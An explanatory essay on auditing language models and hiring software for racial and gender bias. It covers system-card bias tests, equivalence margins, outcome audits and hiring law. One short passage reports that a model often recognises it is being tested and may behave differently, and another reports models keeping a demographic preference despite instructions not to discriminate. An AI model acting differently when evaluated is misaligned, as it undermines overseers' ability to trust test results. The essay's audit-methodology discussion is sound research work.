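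Gao and colleagues argue that a screening system fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it favours either group. On this view, a white man who loses an interview because of his name suffers the same wrong as a Black woman who loses one because of hers. He may never have benefited from discrimination, and American employment law protects him too. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the audit by Gaebler and colleagues also cautions against treating the reversal as a "fairness fix".

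The scale of automated hiring strengthens this argument. Bone and colleagues measured the share of candidates whom at least nine of their ten models chose less than half the time. Post-training raised that share from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. If models also share a demographic preference, employers will reproduce it even when they use different models.

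Supporters of compensatory preference can respond that treating identical résumés alike is not neutral when some applicants have already faced discrimination. If a Black applicant had to overcome more obstacles to earn the same qualifications, her résumé may understate her ability. She may also lose interviews at companies where people make the decisions, and a small preference from a model would partly offset that loss. On this view, removing the preference would leave her worse off overall.

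Some of the models' behaviour resembles this reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' test, finished models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills. When résumés listed no work experience, and so didn't show the candidate's skills, the advantages for women and Black candidates fell by about half. The researchers leave open whether the models' assumptions about these groups are accurate.

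Someone who accepts the case for compensation could still object to this form of it. The preference depends on a name or label, so it helps a Black applicant from a wealthy family as much as one from a poor family. It does nothing for disabled candidates, whom employers in the meta-analysis disfavoured even more than Black candidates. People designing a deliberate policy could choose its beneficiaries more carefully and explain their reasons. Disability also complicates simple equal treatment, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers.

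Tamkin and colleagues do not settle the dispute. They say companies, governments and others can use their instructions against discrimination to control how far a model favours any group. One of the instructions tells the model that affirmative action should not affect its decision. A provider could reasonably intend equal treatment by default and let an employer choose another lawful policy. But in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, models kept the preference even when told not to discriminate. An employer would not have got equal treatment by asking for it, or had much control over the size of a compensatory preference.

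## What can an audit establish about a provider's claim of fairness?

An audit can confirm or refute a precise claim, for example that a named model's approval rates for Black and white applicants differ by less than 1 percentage point on a given hiring prompt. It cannot show that the model is fair in general, or that an employer who uses it hires fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic describe bias tests in their 2026 system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. The bias tests measure stereotypes in conversations and in answers to questions, not decisions about applicants, so they do not show either of these things.

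### OpenAI's test with users' names

In April 2026, OpenAI reported a name-swap test in its system card for GPT-5.5. A user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The name is typically male in one version and typically female in the other. GPT-4o, an older model, rates whether the replies differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini.

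OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, or about 1.1 per cent, after the division, so its score on the test prompts was about 11 per cent. Outsiders cannot check the division by ten, because only OpenAI sees its ordinary traffic.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on a par with three earlier models, which scored 0.0128, 0.0100 and 0.0088, but it does not publish margins of error beside the scores. If the score were a simple share of 600 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 would run from about 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, which includes all three earlier scores. A test of this size could therefore miss a moderate improvement or deterioration from one model to the next.

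The test grew out of a larger 2024 study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. They gave ChatGPT the same requests under users' names that suggested different genders and races, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between replies. These appeared in about one in 1,000 responses on average, and in up to about one in 100 for some tasks with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 per cent of the time about gender, but less often about race.

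The current test covers only male and female names, so it gives no information about race. Its scores cannot be compared with the 2024 rates because OpenAI selected the new prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 but charted the results without listing the values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven most important points about the safety of the launch, and none concerns demographic bias.

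Even a perfect score on OpenAI's test would provide little evidence about fairness in hiring, because the names in that test belong to the people using the model, while those in a hiring audit belong to the people being judged. A model could write equally good fairytales for users named Brian and Ashley and still favor one of two equally qualified job applicants with those names.

### Anthropic's test with questions

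Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of questions about characteristics such as age, race, gender and disability. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. One version of the passage gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the 22-year-old could not remember people's names.

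Anthropic reports how often each model answers correctly and whether its errors lean towards stereotypes (a positive bias score) or away from them (a negative one).

| Model | Correct, clue given | Correct, no clue | Bias score, clue given | Bias score, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | +1.93% | +0.52% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.5% | 99.9% | −1.80% | +0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | 99.9% | −1.37% | +0.07% |
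| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.6% | 100% | −1.61% | +0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 97.5% | −0.67% | +1.41% |

Anthropic describes the bias scores on questions with a clue as close to zero, but does not say how far from zero a score must be to cause concern. It also does not report the number of questions or the margin of error for this test.

Sonnet 5's lower accuracy comes almost entirely from questions where the passage gives the answer but the model responds that nobody can tell. It does this slightly more often when the right answer contradicts a stereotype, which explains its positive bias score. Such responses are fairly harmless in a quiz, but a model that screens job applicants usually has to answer yes or no, and BBQ does not test what the model does when it has to choose.

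Anthropic ran BBQ on Sonnet 5 without the system prompt and with extended reasoning switched off, although reasoning is on by default. The scores therefore come from a configuration that many users will never encounter.

### Making a claim testable

The summaries of these tests are often too vague to check. Anthropic wrote that on several kinds of safety test, including bias, Opus 4.8 "generally performs as well as, or better than, Opus 4.7". It also described Sonnet 5's performance on bias and integrity as similar to that of previous models. On BBQ questions with a clue, Sonnet 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 but not to Sonnet 4.6, which answered 88.1 per cent correctly.

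To test a claim of fairness, an outsider first has to fill in what it leaves out.

| Missing detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups and cue | Black and white applicants, signalled by name |
| Decision | Whether to offer a phone interview for an entry-level job |
| Measure and margin | Approval rates less than 1 percentage point apart, in either direction |
| Model version | Gemma 4 31B |
| Setting | A fixed hiring prompt, at temperature 0 |

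If the provider will not specify these details, the outsider may have to choose them herself. She is then testing her own interpretation of the claim and should publish that interpretation with the result. For example, a gap in hiring decisions would not refute OpenAI's score for stereotypes in conversation, because OpenAI made no claim about hiring when it reported that score.

An outside auditor can run the test itself with ordinary paid access. She must be able to send prompts, save the replies and choose the model version, but she doesn't need to see the model's internal workings or training data.

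### A worked example

Suppose a software supplier claims that its screening tool, which uses Google's Gemma 4 31B, treats Black and white applicants equally. The supplier and its claim are invented, but Gao and colleagues provide real results for the model. The testable version of the claim is that the model's callback rates for Black and white names differ by less than 1 percentage point when it is run at temperature 0 with Gao and colleagues' prompt.

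Gemma made different decisions in 547 of 24,024 pairs and favoured Black names by 0.67 points. That corresponds to about 354 pairs in which only the Black candidate got a callback and 193 in which only the white candidate did, a difference of 161. The formula used earlier for GPT-3.5 gives a standard error of 0.097 percentage points. The 90 per cent confidence interval, which an equivalence test uses, extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.51 to 0.83 points in favour of Black candidates. (The calculation treats the pairs as independent, which made almost no difference to the interval for GPT-3.5.)

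The verdict depends on the margin.

| Margin | Where the interval lies | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Entirely inside the margin | Accept |
| 0.75 points | Partly inside and partly outside | Undecided |
| 0.5 points | Entirely outside the margin | Reject |

With a margin of 1 point, the auditor accepts the claim because she has shown that the gap is small, even though it is clearly not zero. Since the same data can support all three verdicts, she has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, a provider could choose 1 point and a critic half a point, and each could claim that the audit proved them right.

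A much smaller audit would probably have been inconclusive. If the auditor had expected no gap, she would have planned for about 1,950 pairs. With the same share of discordant pairs and the same gap, the interval would have run from about 0.1 to 1.2 points, so she could not have accepted or rejected a claim with a 1-point margin.

No statistical rule determines the right margin. The four-fifths rule, American regulators' 80 per cent threshold for the adverse impact ratio, is far too loose for this purpose. If a tool called back 53 per cent of one group, it could call back as few as 42.4 per cent of another and still meet the rule, a gap of 10.6 percentage points between otherwise identical applicants. A better starting point is the number of applicants who would lose an interview at a given gap.

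### What the outsider cannot see

The supplier's real tool may behave differently from the model in the audit. The operator's system prompt is usually hidden and can change the answers a great deal. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately 63 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 90 per cent of the time on claude.ai, the company's consumer website, with its system prompt. These figures show how much a model that developers rent can differ from the consumer product of the same name, though they do not concern demographic bias.

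The amount of reasoning matters too. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those settings account for most use. An employer who pays for more reasoning uses a configuration those tests did not cover.

Providers also change models after release. OpenAI added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra system card on 22 September, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists October 2026 updates to both models. An audit from September might therefore describe a version that users no longer get. Comparisons between system cards have the same weakness. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

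An outsider can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and by rerunning part of the audit at intervals. If a fixed set of prompts starts to produce different decisions more often than the instability floor predicts, something has probably changed, though she may not be able to find out what.

The model may also detect the audit. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models did that it is being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

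The employer's own configuration can also affect the results. For example, company descriptions and strict selection produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* recommends that audits match how the model is actually used.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides responsibility between the provider and the company that deploys the model. It argues that providers should study how their development decisions affect fairness, or at least reveal enough for outside researchers to do so, and should disclose whom they supply. Because deployers are closer to the people affected, they should disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system, and evaluate it rigorously. An outsider needs information from both, because the decision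 depends on both the base model and the employer's instructions.

Finally, a person may review the model's answer. Suppose a model recommends 52 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, and recruiters interview 30 per cent of the people it recommends and 10 per cent of those it does not. If the recruiters treat the two groups alike, the interview rates are 20.4 and 20.0 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. But recruiters may have preferences of their own, which could widen the gap or reverse it, so an audit of the model alone cannot establish how interview rates differ between the groups.

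### Four million real applications

Outcome audits avoid some of these blind spots because they examine the decisions a deployed system made about real people. In May 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* described a study of 3.4 million people who submitted 4 million applications for 1,700 jobs at 150 employers. One supplier's software labelled every application "recommend" or "do not recommend". The supplier uses machine learning models, which may not be language models.

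The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each job separately, and flagged a job if the software recommended any group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group it recommended most often. They found that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants had applied for a job where the software disadvantaged their group in this way. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have reached the next stage.

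The 26 per cent figure is the share of Black applicants who applied for a flagged job, including those the software recommended. It does not mean that the software rejected 26 per cent of Black applicants because of their race.

When the researchers pooled all the jobs, the adverse impact disappeared. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs.

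| Jobs | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 800 (40%) | 800 (40%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal for the two groups, although both kinds of job fail the four-fifths rule when taken separately. A provider that publishes only a pooled ratio could therefore give an accurate number from which a finance applicant learns nothing about her chances.

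Ratios calculated separately for each job are less precise because each is based on fewer applicants. Suppose 50 Black and 250 white people apply for a job, and the software recommends each applicant with a probability of 40 per cent. The Black applicants' recommendation rate would still fall below four-fifths of the white applicants' rate by chance about one time in eight. The average job in the Stanford study had about 2,350 applications. If 235 of those came from Black applicants and 1,175 from white applicants, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, unless a large share of the applicants applied for jobs with far fewer applications.

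The study also reports that the tools reject the same applicants wherever they apply. A correspondence audit of a single decision cannot detect this because it does not track applicants across employers.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Outcome audits still cannot separate bias from differences in qualifications, as with the Texas teaching applicants. Two invented systems show why an outsider may need both kinds of audit. Each system screens two groups of 1,000 applicants.

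System A ignores names and recommends everyone who has had no long break in employment. It therefore recommends 600 applicants from the first group and 420 from the second. System B assesses qualifications, and would recommend 500 applicants from the first group and 560 from the second if it did not see their names. But it marks down applicants with names associated with the second group, so it recommends 60 fewer of them.

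| System | First group recommended | Second group recommended | Impact ratio | Gap when only the name changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 0 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 6 points |

System A passes the correspondence audit but fails the four-fifths rule. Whether its rule on employment breaks is justified depends on whether those breaks predict job performance, which neither audit measures. System B has a perfect impact ratio but discriminates against 60 people. Only a test that changes the name on the same applications would find them.

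The two audits also require different access. Anyone who can use System B can test it by swapping names, but only the supplier, the employers, and researchers working with them have the records of real applicants. An outsider who wants to check outcomes therefore usually depends on disclosure that is either voluntary or required by law.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The summary must include impact ratios, based on either selection rates or the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them.

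These are outcome measures, so System B would look perfect in the published summary. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and the city's rules sometimes allow an employer to rely on an audit that combines data from several employers. Combining data this way can hide problems, as the Stanford result shows.

American anti-discrimination law applies to hiring whether or not a city requires an audit. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true. Audits of general-purpose language models cannot show this either, because they do not test Workday's software or how its customers set it up.

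The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers will have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements, and monitor the system after it goes into use. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
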